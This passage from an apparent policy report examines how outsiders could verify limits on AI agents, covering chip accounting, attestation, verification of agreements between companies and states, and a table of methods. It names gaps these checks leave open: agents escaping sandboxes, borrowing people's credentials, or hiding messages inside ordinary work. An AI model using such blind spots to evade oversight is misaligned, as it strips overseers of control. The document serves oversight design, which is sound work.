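Attestation reveals fewer secrets than an audit, because the outsider sees a fingerprint of the software, not the data. Somebody must still examine the software that the fingerprint identifies. Apple published its server software, but a developer that wants to keep its harness confidential could instead show it to a trusted reviewer, who would sign the approved version.

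### Accounting for the chips

Attestation proves what a machine runs only if that machine reports. To find machines that don't, an inspector can start from the hardware. The largest models need specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers, so the inspector can count the chips fairly well using sales records and visits to data centres. If each chip also produced a signed record of its work, the inspector could add up the records and see how much computing remained unexplained.

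The share of chip time left unexplained must be very small to be reassuring. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and the records account for 98% of their time. The other 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips running constantly. If the model can run on a server with eight chips, that is enough for 250 servers, each running many agents at once. Some of the gap would have harmless causes, such as chips breaking down or waiting for data, but the inspector couldn't tell how much. This kind of accounting is therefore much better at revealing a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips for months, than at revealing a small group of agents running without a sandbox.

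Such records could reveal the size and timing of a developer's experiments, and competitors could infer a lot from both. An inspector might need only the totals and a signed statement that each job used an approved environment.

### Agreements between companies and states

Rival companies that agreed to keep a limit would need evidence that the others were keeping it, without having to reveal trade secrets. A neutral body could hold the evidence and tell each company only whether the others had passed. A company could then be reassured that its rival's sandbox was still closed without learning how capable the rival's next model is, which would be more dangerous to disclose.

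States have the same problem with less trust and higher stakes. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state would want an agreement because taking precautions alone weakens its own industry, and it may still suffer the hazards that other states' systems create. The paper identifies more than 20 mechanisms for checking that large-scale development and deployment follow agreed rules about models, data and code. It groups them into six layers, each with one mechanism for every part of the verification task, so a layer is something like a complete inspection system built from similar tools. One of the mechanisms is a hardware-backed certificate of the work a machine has done.

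The paper also warns that some checks would not reveal large deployments hidden from the public, such as disinformation farms, cyberattack operations and unsafe research. States have more ways than companies to hide the buildings used for such deployments.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) groups its methods by the policy they would verify. One method it considers relatively promising is a cap on how fast chips can exchange data with chips outside their own group. Training a large model across many groups of chips requires far more data exchange between them than answering users' requests does, so a suitable cap could hinder such training while still allowing models to answer requests. This would help verify a pause in training, but it wouldn't show whether an agent inside one group has a sandbox or asks before it deletes a file. The paper calls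 research on AI verification nascent. Some of the work has to happen in sequence and can't be sped up with more staff, so it needs to start well before an agreement does.

Most of the verification that the five limits need is easier than tracking what every chip is doing. A company could start this month with network tests from inside the sandbox, lists of credentials, logs whose fingerprints are held outside the company, and audits with confidential access. Attestation of server software also works now, as Apple's service shows, but adapting it to an agent's harness would take engineering and the cooperation of the services that agents use. Embedded evaluators need office space and a legal agreement, but no new technology. There is not yet a way to produce a nearly complete account of every chip's activity that rival states could both trust.

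### Matching methods to limits

The easiest credible way to verify a limit depends on who outside the developer can observe it. Customers see confirmation prompts, so testers can buy the product and check them without the developer's help. Whoever issues an agent's credentials already knows how much access they grant. No one outside the developer can observe a training sandbox, so verifying a commitment to use one requires an inspector on site.

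| Limit | Cheapest credible method | What it would still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human confirmation of a short list of actions | Outside testers buy the product and check that each listed action triggers a prompt | Whether people read the prompts, and whether internal agents have them |
| Permission gating | A tamper-evident log, compared with the records of the services that the agent uses | Actions on systems that keep no independent record |
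| Least privilege | An auditor gets the list of credentials and their rights directly from the services that issued them | Agents that borrow a person's credentials |
| Sandbox in products | Outside testers probe the network from inside and try to escape | Flaws that only a stronger model would find |
| Sandbox in training and testing | An embedded evaluator checks each environment before use and looks for unlisted ones | Runs on computers rented elsewhere |
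| Bounded memory | The code-word test, with attestation if the developer runs the servers | Messages disguised as ordinary work |
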